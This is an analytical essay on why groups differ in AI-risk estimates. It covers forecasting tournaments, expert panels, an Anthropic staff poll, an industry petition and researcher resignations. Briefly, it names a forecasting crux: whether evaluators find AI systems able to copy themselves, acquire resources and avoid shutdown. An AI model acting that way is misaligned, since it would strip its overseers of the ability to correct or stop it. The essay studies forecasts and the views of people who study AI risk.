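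Philosophers of religion are a good comparison for AI safety specialists, since people choose both specialisms partly because they already accept a central claim, that God exists or that advanced AI is dangerous. Philosophy of religion shows that this selection can be very strong. If nobody in the 2009 PhilPapers survey had changed their mind about God, theists would have been about 15 times as likely as other philosophers to specialise in philosophy of religion. A ratio of five would be enough to explain the gap in concern between the 2026 summit and AI conference authors.

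It fits the conference authors much less well. Their median estimate of the risk was 5%. Few of them had thought a great deal about smarter-than-human machines, so not many can have entered AI because of a view about extinction. They may have been selected for enthusiasm about technology, which could affect their estimates indirectly. They are more like the toxicologists, although authors in industry and universities gave the same median estimate of extinction risk.

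De Cruz's method would also be less reliable in AI. A philosopher can remember having been an atheist, but a researcher who now puts the risk at 10% may not know what number they would have given as a student, or may never have considered the question. AI surveys could instead ask whether people had heard the case for extinction risk before choosing their field, and whether they found it convincing then. They would need to ask people who had left the field too, since De Cruz's results show how much a missing group could change the findings.

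Philosophers of religion also cannot check their answers against events, whereas AI researchers can check some of their forecasts within a few years.

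## Forecasting tournaments that compare AI experts with outside forecasters

Forecasting tournaments make this kind of check easier, because experts and outsiders answer the same questions and the organisers later score both. The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies prediction, ran the largest one on threats to humanity, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, from June to October 2022. It compared 89 experts on AI, biological threats, nuclear war and climate change with 80 superforecasters, who had earned that title without reference to AI. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the institute defines a superforecaster as someone who either finished in the top 2% for accuracy in one year of a tournament sponsored by an American intelligence research agency or did very well on a public site for geopolitical forecasts.

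### Recruitment, stages and incentives

The institute's research director, Ezra Karger, describes the recruitment in Rodriguez and Harris's *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (2024). The organisers wrote to universities, companies and think tanks, and asked their own contacts to pass the invitation on. About 500 people applied, and research assistants decided who counted as an expert in which field. Karger calls the participants a convenience sample of people willing to spend four months on the project.

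The organisers also recruited through a forum for effective altruists. In their notice, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, they asked applicants to begin by answering questions about their views on existential risk. About 42% of the experts had been to an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, according to the full report as quoted by commenters on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. But the experts weren't all safety specialists. They ranged from well-published AI researchers to graduate students with a background in synthetic biology and generalists at think tanks, according to Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*.

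Participants first made forecasts alone. They then joined teams made up only of experts or only of superforecasters and revised their answers. In the third stage the organisers merged these into mixed teams, and in the last stage each team saw other teams' forecasts. At every stage participants wrote out their reasons, which came to more than five million words.

Teammates voted on who had given the most useful explanations, and the winners received cash prizes. The organisers also set money aside to reward accurate short-run forecasts in 2024 and 2030. A small bonus payable in 2100 would do little to motivate forecasters in 2022, so on the long-run questions participants gave their own estimates without any reward, then earned money for predicting what superforecasters and other experts would say. Karger's team had tried this method on 1,500 members of the public, using questions whose answers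 soon became known. People paid to match superforecasters did about as well as people paid to be right, and both groups did better than people who received no incentive.

### Extinction from AI and extinction from all causes

In this tournament, a catastrophe meant the death of more than 10% of the world's population within five years, and extinction meant the population falling below 5,000. The table gives the median estimates for 2100. In estimates for a single danger, "experts" means specialists in that danger, and in estimates for all causes, it means every expert in the tournament.

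| Outcome by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe, all causes | 20% | 9% |
| Extinction, all causes | 6% | 1% |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 12% | 2.13% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |
| Extinction caused by nuclear war | 0.55% | 0.074% |
| Extinction from asteroids and other non-human causes | 0.004% | Almost the same |

People often mix up the second and fourth rows. Karger himself, later in the same interview, gives the figures for extinction from AI as 6% and 1%, which are the figures for all causes. The mistake is easy to make because the AI experts' initial estimate for AI alone was also 6%, though their final estimate was 3%.

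The choice between the two groups' forecasts can matter a lot. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) treats the tournament as the best available source on future biological catastrophes, and Rodriguez notes that the paper's results differ greatly depending on whether it uses the experts' forecasts or the superforecasters'.

The experts' estimates were seven or eight times as high as the superforecasters' for both AI and nuclear war, but were not higher for asteroids. Forecasters can base asteroid estimates on a long geological record of impacts. Without such a record they have to rely on judgement, which their existing leanings can influence. Participants who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high ones for engineered diseases and nuclear weapons, much as the Canadian toxicologists who feared one hazard feared others. Karger thinks this may reflect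 a general belief about how fragile the world is, but adds that it could also be a reasonable view of AI if people expect AI to make the other dangers worse.

### Why months of argument changed so little

At the start, the AI experts' median for extinction from AI was 6% and the superforecasters' was 0.5%. The gap fell from 5.5 percentage points to about 2.6, nearly all of it because the experts lowered their forecasts. The ratio of the two medians fell only from 12 to 8. Karger doesn't put much weight even on this narrowing, because there was news about AI during those months and the usual significance test treats teammates' forecasts as independent.

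The experts' median could also have fallen because the more worried experts were more likely to drop out. According to a commenter on the institute's announcement, 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. Suppose half of a group of 40 experts put the risk above 5%. If 13 of them and 7 of the less worried experts left, only 7 of the remaining 20 would be above 5%, so the median would fall although nobody had changed their mind. Karger accepts that the dropouts are a big problem for measuring changes of opinion, but he doubts that they distort the final estimates much, because those who stayed hardly changed their estimates.

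Several participants blamed the format. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* quotes Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was more worried about AI than most. He thought the organisers should have focused mostly on a few central disagreements instead of spreading the arguments over 59 questions. He noticed no one with substantial machine learning expertise among the experts he met. He also said that many superforecasters suspected recent progress in AI was more hype, and that he could not get them to look closely enough to see why he disagreed. Others, commenting on the announcement, described slow replies, hasty notes and teammates who were little more than anonymous usernames. Karger, who followed the discussions as they happened, saw some excellent exchanges and some that felt like "two 10-year-olds arguing about something they didn't really understand".

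*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), a journal article by the tournament's organisers, offers a less flattering explanation. It suggests that people looked for evidence to confirm what they already believed, and did so more freely when they were unlikely to be proved wrong soon. In support, the organisers report that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years, and overestimated how much long-range risk other people saw. The first finding can also be explained without bias, since someone who thinks AI becomes dangerous only once it surpasses people has no reason to make unusual forecasts for 2024. The overestimates are harder to explain this way, and are what one would expect from people who mostly discuss AI risk with others who share their worry.

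People who disagreed sharply about extinction gave similar answers to the 45 shorter-run questions, so the two sides had few near-term predictions on which to test each other.

### The follow-up with sceptical and concerned participants

In April and May 2023 the institute tried again with fewer people and more help. Rosenberg and colleagues recruited 11 "skeptics" and 11 "concerned" participants. The skeptics were nine superforecasters and two experts from the tournament who had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% and had explained their reasoning well. The concerned group consisted of AI safety researchers and generalists who knew a lot about AI, all expected to put the chance above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, made the first recommendations for this group.

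The sceptics read a recommended set of writings on AI risk and questioned specialists from organisations including Google DeepMind. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side and tried to summarise that person's view. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31 hours.

The question was now whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning either extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. Neither group's median forecast changed much. The sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three of them did so because of how governments and the public had reacted to GPT-4, which they could have learned about from the news.

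Misunderstanding doesn't explain this result, because by the end each group could list the other's best arguments much as that group would have put them. In Field's survey, the least worried researchers were often those who knew least about safety arguments, but the sceptics in this study had studied the arguments for weeks and were still unconvinced.

However, the institute recruited people who were unlikely to change their minds. It chose sceptics who had already taken part in the tournament and given an estimate below 1%, which left out any superforecaster whom the arguments had persuaded in 2022. The concerned participants had probably heard the common objections many times. The study shows how far people with settled views move when they argue carefully, but not how newcomers would respond.

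Participants also searched for "cruxes", events by 2030 that would change their estimates. One of the best was whether an independent evaluator such as METR would find that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. Learning the answer would narrow the 22.7-percentage-point gap between a typical pair of participants by an expected 1.2 points. The sceptics gave such a finding about a 1% chance, but said it would raise their estimate of catastrophe from 0.1% to about 1%.

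The remaining disagreement was mostly about the longer term. Both groups expected AI to exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant areas by 2100, with median probabilities of 90% among the sceptics and 88% among the concerned. But the concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. The sceptics gave a 30% chance of very bad outcomes from AI over the next thousand years, including extinction or a halving of the population, compared with 40% for the concerned group.

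The two groups also started from different assumptions about what normally happens. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, that killing everyone is very hard, and that long chains of theoretical reasoning often fail. The concerned group thought of the large mammals that died out on most continents after humans arrived. People held these assumptions before they formed views on AI, and the assumptions apply to more than AI, so they could easily influence who goes into AI safety and who takes up forecasting elections.

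### Selection among experts and among forecasters

Critics of the tournament argued that the experts were worried about AI because people who already had that worry were more likely to enter the field. The share of effective altruists among the experts suggests that many came from a community where concern about AI was common.

The invitation may also have filtered the experts. A commenter on the announcement argued that superforecasters enter tournaments routinely, whereas it is odd for an expert to agree to spend months debating existential risk with strangers. Experts who do may be unusually open to strange ideas, including the idea that AI will kill everyone. The commenter suggested inviting university staff and doctoral students who don't work on existential risk, to see whether those who accepted were just as worried.

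Defenders of the experts replied that the same reasoning applies to the forecasters. A talented forecaster who comes to believe that AI may well cause a catastrophe has good reason to stop predicting elections and work on AI safety. Those who remain general forecasters would then be those who found the arguments unconvincing. As some evidence of this, several people in the follow-up's concerned group had strong public forecasting records. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* describes how Eli Lifland, a leader of the successful forecasting group Samotsvety, helped write forecasts for *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress.

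Departures more plausibly explain part of the gap than all of it, though, because explaining all of it would require a great many. Suppose that 20 of the 80 superforecasters put the risk of extinction from AI at 3% or more, and the other 60 put it lower. For the original group to have had a median of 3%, like the AI experts, it must have contained 60 people at 3% or more to balance the 60 below. Forty of those more worried forecasters would then have left, and none of the others. Most superforecasters also have other jobs and forecast in their spare time, so they could become worried about AI without giving up forecasting.

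Karger also saw selection in the opposite direction. Three superforecasters told him they wouldn't take part because they thought the experts were wrong about these dangers, which left the group slightly more worried than it would have been. Adding three people to 80 would hardly move a median, but others may have declined without giving a reason. The most worried experts may have been too busy trying to prevent disasters to join. Karger is less concerned about this because his experts' estimates resemble those in earlier studies, but those studies mostly questioned similar people and could easily have the same bias.

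Forecasters who follow AI closely give different answers from other forecasters. According to Astral Codex Ten, users of the forecasting site Metaculus put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 6% in the summer of 2022, about three times the superforecasters' figure. 80,000 Hours reports that the forecasting group Samotsvety gave AGI about a 28% chance of arriving by 2030, while the tournament's superforecasters gave it a 25% chance of arriving by the late 2040s. Samotsvety made its forecast in 2023, after ChatGPT's release, so timing explains some of this difference. Samotsvety also chose to study AI in depth, so here too it is hard to separate the effect of what forecasters learned from the effect of who chose to study the subject.

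### The expert panel since 2025

The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a standing group, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, every month. The panel began in June 2025 and is due to run for three years. It includes AI scientists, industry leaders, economists and policy researchers, along with superforecasters and members of the public. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), published in June, reports answers from April and May.

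One question was about AI that can outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, for at most five times the cost of a person. The median expert and the median superforecaster each gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such AI exists. Assuming it happens, the experts' median date was 2050 and the superforecasters' was 2047. Together, these medians imply only about a 40% chance by 2050, because the dates don't account for the 20% chance that it doesn't happen this century.

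If people became AI experts mainly because they expected rapid progress, experts should give earlier dates than others, as AGI researchers did in forecasts from before 2012. Experts in the 2022 tournament still did, expecting AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030, while superforecasters expected 2035. By 2026 the order had reversed on more than one question. For example, the panel's superforecasters expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by 2028, while the experts expected this by 2030.

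The superforecasters were also more hopeful. About 70% of them expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 58% of the experts and 42% of the public. If the field's tendency to attract enthusiasts alone explained the experts' views, the experts would have been the most hopeful group.

The reversal may partly reflect who is on the panel. Economists and policy researchers had less reason than AGI researchers to start out expecting early dates, and superforecasters who agree to answer questions about AI every month are probably more interested in it than most. The three-year difference is also small compared with the experts' own middle range, which runs from 2039 to 2065. The question is also about when most panellists will *agree* that such AI exists, so someone who expects colleagues to be slow to admit it should give a later date. Questions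 settled by the panel's own opinion are easy to misread, and the Forecasting Research Institute corrected the report summarised in its *Introducing LEAP* after a reader found an error in how the report described one.

*A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* (2026) notes that a group's average can move simply because different people are forecasting. The panel can rule this out because the same 264 experts and superforecasters answered twice, nine months apart. They rated how important AI would be by 2040 on a scale where 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The superforecasters moved about twice as far, so their lower average in 2025 evidently didn't reflect a fixed temperament.

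### How the forecasts have turned out

The Forecasting Research Institute has scored the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that now have answers. Its *What did forecasters get right and wrong* shows that both groups underestimated AI progress on four questions, the superforecasters more so. Three asked how well AI would do on tests of mathematics (MATH), general knowledge (MMLU) and reading long texts (QuALITY). The fourth was about the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI reached gold-medal level in July 2025.

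| What happened | Probability from experts | Probability from superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH result | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU result | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY result | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Each of the four results was two to four times as likely on the experts' forecasts as on the superforecasters'. The results aren't independent, because the same rapid improvement in language models caused all of them. It is therefore safer to treat them as one surprise, which favours the experts by about 2.5 to 1, than to multiply the ratios, which would favour them by about 65 to 1.

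Over all 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate. Neither beat two simple rules, one assuming that nothing would change and the other that current trends would continue. On climate technology the experts did worse than the superforecasters. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but it actually cost $7.50. Both groups overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would be removing from the air, and the experts overestimated it by more. In both fields the experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI, where progress was fast, but less accurate on climate technology, where it was slower. If people choose a field because they believe in its technology, their forecasts would show this pattern.

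In a newer comparison, *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored how well superforecasters, AI researchers, company leaders and he himself had predicted about 18 months of AI progress. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, had argued in March 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility. He later joined the institute's panel, so some of his predictions are formal.

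| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, at the end of 2026 | Todd: 32% | 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, at the end of 2026 | Todd: 23%, well above each group's average | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Longest software task AI completes with 80% reliability by the end of 2026 | Most forecasters: 3 hours; Todd: 6 hours | Just over 3 hours by May 2026 |
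| Share of work tasks done with AI help at the end of 2025 | Most forecasters: 4% | 5.7% |
| Yearly rate of revenue at OpenAI and Anthropic combined, end of 2026 | Superforecasters: $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| First solution of a major open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem | AI researchers: about 2054 | Apparently a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, and hundreds of other open problems by October |

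Todd concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress most, and that AI experts underestimated it less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. By his rule of thumb, what they said would happen in six months took six to 18 months. Most forecasters were right that AI would not yet have large effects on economic output or employment.

The ranking depends on which experts one means. AI researchers made the largest error in the table, in AI Impacts' survey of December 2024, which Todd quotes. More than 1,000 conference authors gave a median date of about 2054 for an achievement such as solving a Millennium Prize problem. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, about 28 years earlier, and that by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems. He had thought there was a 7% chance of such an achievement by the end of 2027.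 He names Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, as one of the few who predicted it, in July 2025. Among many public predictions a few will always come true, so one success found afterwards is weak evidence of Schmidt's judgement in general.

Scoring early also favours people who expect fast progress. A forecast that something will happen in 2054 is proved wrong as soon as it happens in 2026, but a forecast that something will happen by 2030 can't be proved wrong until 2030. For example, Todd's own prediction of $225 billion in revenue for the leading AI companies by the end of 2026 may prove too high, but it wasn't yet due when he wrote. Early scoring may therefore overstate the optimists' lead somewhat, but it doesn't fully account for it, since AI had passed several forecasts for the end of 2026 months ahead of time.

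### How a selected group can be more accurate

Company leaders are perhaps the most obviously selected group. 80,000 Hours notes that they are bound to be enthusiastic about AI and need to raise money, but also that they see the next generation of systems before anyone else and have been among the most accurate about recent progress. Both can be true, because selection can shift a group's average view either toward the truth or away from it.

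Suppose a population expects an event in the year *m* on average, the event really happens earlier, in the year *t*, and selection gives some group an average *d* years earlier than the population's. The group will be closer to the truth than the population whenever

0 < *d* < 2(*m* − *t*).

If most people expect something in 2040 and it happens in 2030, any group whose average forecast falls between 2020 and 2040 is more accurate than they are. A group of enthusiasts could land in that range without any special knowledge. Scoring them on questions where progress was slow, as well as on those where it was fast, would help show whether they know more. The experts in the 2022 tournament were closer on AI and further off on climate technology, which looks more like a tendency to expect fast progress than better judgement. But the specialists in the two fields were different people, so the AI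 experts may have had real knowledge that the climate experts lacked.

### From capabilities to catastrophe

A good record of forecasting AI progress would not settle the tournament's dispute about extinction, because that dispute was not mainly about progress. After the tournament, the institute asked superforecasters to assume that AGI would arrive by 2070, and their median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI rose from 0.38% to 1%. Correcting even a very large mistake about timing would therefore close at most about a quarter of the gap with the experts' 3%, and less if the experts raised their own estimate on the same assumption. The follow-up showed this more clearly, because two groups that agreed almost exactly on the chance of powerful AI by 2100 put the chance of catastrophe at 20% and 0.12%.

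The institute also checked whether short-run accuracy was correlated with views of long-run danger, and all the correlations were close to zero. The scores so far therefore give little reason to prefer either view, though they don't show that both are equally good. Neither a company leader who was right about software benchmarks nor a superforecaster who was wrong about them has a track record of predicting human extinction.

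Waiting for the outcome will do less than one might hope to show which group forecast better. Before the tournament, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock warned in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) that feedback in this area is slow and good early indicators are hard to find. The experts' estimate implies a 97% chance that AI will not cause human extinction by 2100, and the superforecasters' estimate implies a 99.62% chance. The likelihood ratio is about 1.03, so 78 years of survival would barely favour the superforecasters. Extinction would favour the experts by about eight to one, but no one would be alive to score the forecasts.

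Events short of extinction could be more informative, if the two sides agree beforehand on what each event would mean. In the follow-up, the sceptics mostly needed to see dangerous behaviour in real systems before they would worry more, while the concerned group would be reassured if years of progress passed without it. Both groups accepted as a test whether AI can copy itself and avoid shutdown, a question that resolves in 2030. The tournament's next questions also resolve that year, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say that AGI exists. The experts gave that a 9% chance and the superforecasters 1%.

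## Staff of frontier AI companies: who joins, who signs and who leaves

Company leaders have forecast recent AI progress fairly well, and their employees expect much more progress. In August 2026 Anthropic polled its employees and US adults about what AI would be able to do. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports that 91% of the employees who answered, but 39% of US adults, expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030.

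### How Anthropic polled its staff and the public

The Korean summary *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (Park, 2026) reports that respondents saw eight tasks, ranging from everyday emails to a Nobel-level scientific discovery. For each, they chose when AI would be able to do it as well as a skilled professional, whether or not any company would use it that way. The two groups gave similar answers about what AI could do already but disagreed about the years ahead.

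The polling company Morning Consult surveyed 10,980 adults from an online panel that people join by choice, then weighted the responses to match the population by age, sex, education and other characteristics. Anthropic ran the staff poll internally over four days. It received 1,334 responses from all departments and didn't weight them.

Anthropic had more than 5,000 employees by November, according to *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026). If everyone was invited, roughly a quarter responded, or somewhat more if the company was smaller in August. If we assume nothing about the other 3,700 or so, the share of all staff expecting a Nobel-level discovery could be anywhere from 24% to 98%.

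The low end of that range isn't believable. For the true share among staff to be 39%, like the public's, employees who expected such a discovery would have to be about 16 times as likely to answer as their colleagues. A ratio of 2.5 is more plausible, since enthusiasts may enjoy a poll about the future of AI, but it would lower the 91% only to 80%. Non-response could therefore have exaggerated the gap, but it can't account for most of it.

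The two polls also treated uncertainty differently. The public could answer "don't know", and between 12% and 21% did so, depending on the question. Sacher and colleagues left these people out of the percentages. Counting them would lower the public's 39% to between 31% and 34%. Employees could skip a question but couldn't answer "don't know", so some who were unsure may have guessed.

Some of the other gaps in the report are not really disagreements. American workers expected AI to be able to do 28% of their own work by 2030, on average, while Anthropic's employees expected 75%. Both answers can be right, because a nurse and a programmer do different work. The Nobel question is a better comparison because both groups were forecasting the same thing.

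Sacher and colleagues also put each person's answers into an economic model to calculate the US growth they implied for 2030. The median was 5.4% for the public and 17.1% for staff. But the calculation included only people who answered every question it needed, about 59% of the adults asked about 2030 and 82% of the employees. Members of the public who felt able to answer everything may have thought more about AI than those who didn't.

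### Entry, inside knowledge and money

Selection on entry could explain the whole gap on the Nobel question if people who expected such a discovery were about 16 times as likely as other Americans to end up at Anthropic. Explaining theism among philosophers of religion requires almost exactly the same strength of selection. But the general public is a poor baseline, because most people lack the training for most of the company's jobs. If 70% of the people who could realistically work there already expected AI to reach that level by 2030, a ratio of a little over four would be enough. That ratio seems modest, because someone who expects AI to stall has an obvious reason to work elsewhere.

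Employees may also know more. Sacher and colleagues found that 59% of staff said a task took a quarter of the time or less with AI, compared with 26% of American adults who used AI at work. In their economic model, differences in beliefs about time savings accounted for more of the gap in growth than differences in any other belief. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) similarly reports that most people find AI only modestly useful, while many of those who build it fear that it could destroy humanity.

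Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, describe the kind of experience that could teach employees to expect rapid change. By August, AI agents were working six hours in interactive sessions for every hour worked by an employee. The researchers also followed the same employees over time and found that their output rose as they adopted new AI tools. This is better evidence than a comparison between heavy and light users, because it can't arise merely from productive people choosing the tools. (People may still adopt a tool just when they start a project that suits it.)

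Working at a frontier AI company could also mislead people. An employee who sees agents writing most of the code around her may expect them to run a laboratory sooner than they will, because laboratory experiments take time and equipment breaks. The change in her forecast would still be a learning effect, even though it made the forecast less accurate.

Anthropic's employees also have money at stake. The company sold shares to the public in November 2026, and Nolan reports a market value of about $1.76 trillion at the end of the first day's trading. Owning shares gives employees a financial reason to believe in rapid progress. But they didn't rate today's AI well above the public's rating, as they should have if money simply made them boast about their product. Among both staff and the public, those who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, a forecast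 that does little to promote the product.

Neither result rules out a subtler influence. Wishful thinking can distort claims about 2030 more easily than claims about what AI does today, because nobody can check the claims about 2030 yet. Karger and colleagues suspected a similar bias in forecasts of extinction.

Events since the poll make the employees' expectation look less extravagant. According to Todd, AI apparently solved a Millennium Prize problem in September. When Morning Consult repeated its questions that month, the share of the public expecting a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 had risen from 39% to 44%. But as with the AGI researchers' early forecasts, even if the employees were right, that would not show why they believed it.

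Comparing new employees with long-serving ones would help separate the effect of who joins from the effect of working at the company. To isolate the effect of money, Anthropic could poll programmers at other firms who use the same tools just as heavily but own no shares in an AI company.

The poll covered AI's abilities, adoption and independence, the time it saves, and people's chances of finding new jobs. It can't show how many of Anthropic's employees fear a catastrophe. To estimate that number, people have mostly relied on what employees sign and what they say when they leave.

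### A request for the means to slow down

In July 2026, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to back international work on "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They argued that the companies believe they may be close to automating AI research, that capabilities could then advance faster than anyone can understand or control them, and that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone.

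The signatories wanted the option to slow down later and didn't ask anyone to slow down yet. A person could support that while thinking the current pace is fine, so the request is much weaker than the view, reportedly held by more than half of AI researchers in November 2026, that developers should slow or stop frontier development.

People also signed for different reasons. Leo Gao of OpenAI described a "deadly race towards an intelligence explosion". John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wanted to help establish common knowledge that coordination might be needed, and hoped companies would start designing the mechanisms voluntarily. Christian Ryan of Anthropic, a foreign national, thought American support mattered for the liberties of the free world. Laura Weidinger of Google wrote that if AI will transform society as electricity did, people should be deliberate about how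 they introduce it. These four would probably give quite different answers to a question about extinction.

When the statement had 1,171 signatories, only 76 of them (about 6%) had added a comment. The comments may come from the people who felt most strongly, so even reading all 76 carefully could give the wrong impression of the other 1,095.

On 28 July the statement had 1,134 signatories, 267 (24%) of them anonymous. By September it had 1,386. The 22% increase could mean that more employees had become worried, but it could equally mean that more had heard of the statement or been asked by a friend to sign. People who change their minds also seldom remove their names, so the total can rise even while support is shrinking.

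### Signatories as a share of staff

The 20 names shown first on the statement's page give a rough idea of where the prominent signatories work.

| Employer | Names among the first 20 |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | 8 |
| OpenAI, including its foundation | 4 |
| Google, including Google DeepMind | 4 |
| Meta | 3 |
| Thinking Machines | 1 |

The signatories include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. Several of them direct research that makes AI more capable, so concern about the pace of AI is evidently not confined to safety teams. But the list puts well-known people first, and the other signatories may be distributed across companies quite differently.

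The share of Anthropic's staff who signed can't have been large. Even if all 1,386 signatories had worked there, they would have made up less than 28% of a workforce of 5,000. If Anthropic employees were eight in every 20 signatories, as they were among the first names, about 550 of them signed, or 11% of the workforce.

For Google and Meta, the share of staff who signed depends on which employees are counted, so critics and supporters of the statement could each choose the denominator that suited them. On the same assumption, about 280 signatories worked at Google, which would be 5.5% of an AI division of 5,000 people but less than 0.3% of a company with over 100,000 employees, most of whom have nothing to do with building advanced AI.

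### What the people who didn't sign may think

A better headcount would still not show the balance of opinion, because a petition records only agreement. Unlike a survey, it gives people no way to say no, so those who read the statement and thought it foolish can't be told apart from those who never saw it.

Imagine a company with 5,000 employees, 500 of whom sign. Very different opinions could produce that number.

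| Employees who hear of the statement | Share of them who agree | Share of those agreeing who sign | Signatures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 10% | 100% | 500 |
| 5,000 | 50% | 20% | 500 |
| 1,250 | 80% | 50% | 500 |

In the first row, nine out of ten employees disagree with the statement. In the last row, four out of five of those who heard about it agree, and the other 3,750 employees never had to decide because they hadn't heard about it. All three rows are consistent with the same number of signatures, and outsiders usually don't know either percentage.

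Some people agree with a statement but keep quiet because they worry about how their manager or a future employer would react, or about an immigration application. The 267 anonymous signatures suggest that a good number of people saw a downside to signing openly, though a few may just value their privacy. Caution probably matters less where the bosses have signed. At Anthropic, where the chief executive and several other founders signed, some employees might even have done so because it looked good.

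Others disagree because they think the statement goes too far, or because they don't trust the US government with such tools. Some may have refused to sign because they think it doesn't go far enough. An employee who wants an immediate halt to automated AI research might see a request for future tools as a way to delay that decision. The non-signatories could therefore include both the most and the least worried people at a company.

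By July 2026, petitions had shown that support for giving the world the ability to slow AI down extended beyond outsiders and a handful of cranks, because named senior people at AI companies had put their reputations behind it. Signing would have been stronger evidence of sincerity if it had required a larger sacrifice, such as committing their own companies to wait. Asking a government to act requires little sacrifice from a company, and an international limit would bind its rivals too.

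To turn the signatures into an estimate of opinion, someone independent could anonymously survey a random sample of employees at each company, showing them the statement and asking whether they agreed with it, had seen it before and had signed it. A few hundred replies would be enough to fill in the percentages missing from the table.

### From OpenAI to Anthropic

People usually give up more by leaving a company than by signing a statement, and those who leave AI companies have repeatedly founded new ones. OpenAI began in 2015 partly out of concern about who would control AGI. Elon Musk, a co-founder, feared that Google would otherwise dominate the field. The founders set OpenAI up as a nonprofit that would develop AI for the benefit of humanity, without having to earn a return for investors.

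Seven OpenAI employees, led by Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, left and founded Anthropic in 2021. Several former employees told Nolan that the group felt OpenAI's leaders didn't take safety seriously enough and weren't trustworthy enough to control such a powerful technology. Some also mentioned personal conflicts between Amodei and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Anthropic had a safety team before it had a product. Most of its early employees came from the AI safety community, and many came from effective altruism.

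One group of people moved from OpenAI to Anthropic. This left OpenAI with fewer employees worried about safety (selection on exit), while Anthropic consisted largely of such employees (selection on entry).

Other safety researchers left OpenAI in 2024 for various stated reasons. Daniel Kokotajlo said he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly as it approached AGI. Jan Leike, who had co-led its team on controlling AI much smarter than people, wrote that safety had come second to products and that his team had struggled to get enough computing power. Ilya Sutskever, his co-leader, left the same week but said he was confident that OpenAI would build safe AGI. John Schulman said he wanted to concentrate on alignment and added that OpenAI had supported such work.

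A count of "safety departures" would include all four, though only Kokotajlo and Leike publicly blamed the company. Sutskever and Schulman may have been tactful, as people often are when they resign, but it would be just as arbitrary to assume that everyone who leaves politely is hiding a grievance.

Leike and Schulman both left OpenAI for Anthropic, and Schulman later moved again. Both signed the 2026 statement, Leike while at Anthropic and Schulman while at Thinking Machines. Their moves would therefore have reduced a count of worried employees at OpenAI by two without changing the total across all the companies.

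### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Anthropic has since lost people for much the same reason its founders left OpenAI. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both companies, announced his resignation in September 2026. MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) reports that he was worried about unsafe development practices and about people underestimating what AI can do. He blamed competition and told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that "if you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners". He gave up his shares to leave.

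Coxon gave up shares in Anthropic two months before it went public, which is strong evidence that he meant what he said but much weaker evidence that he was right, because people also make large sacrifices for mistaken beliefs. Having to give up shares may also keep other employees who share his view from leaving. Someone with a mortgage and most of their wealth in the company's shares has to be very sure before giving them up. If employees can sell their shares more easily now that Anthropic is public, more of the worried ones may leave, even if they are no more worried than before.

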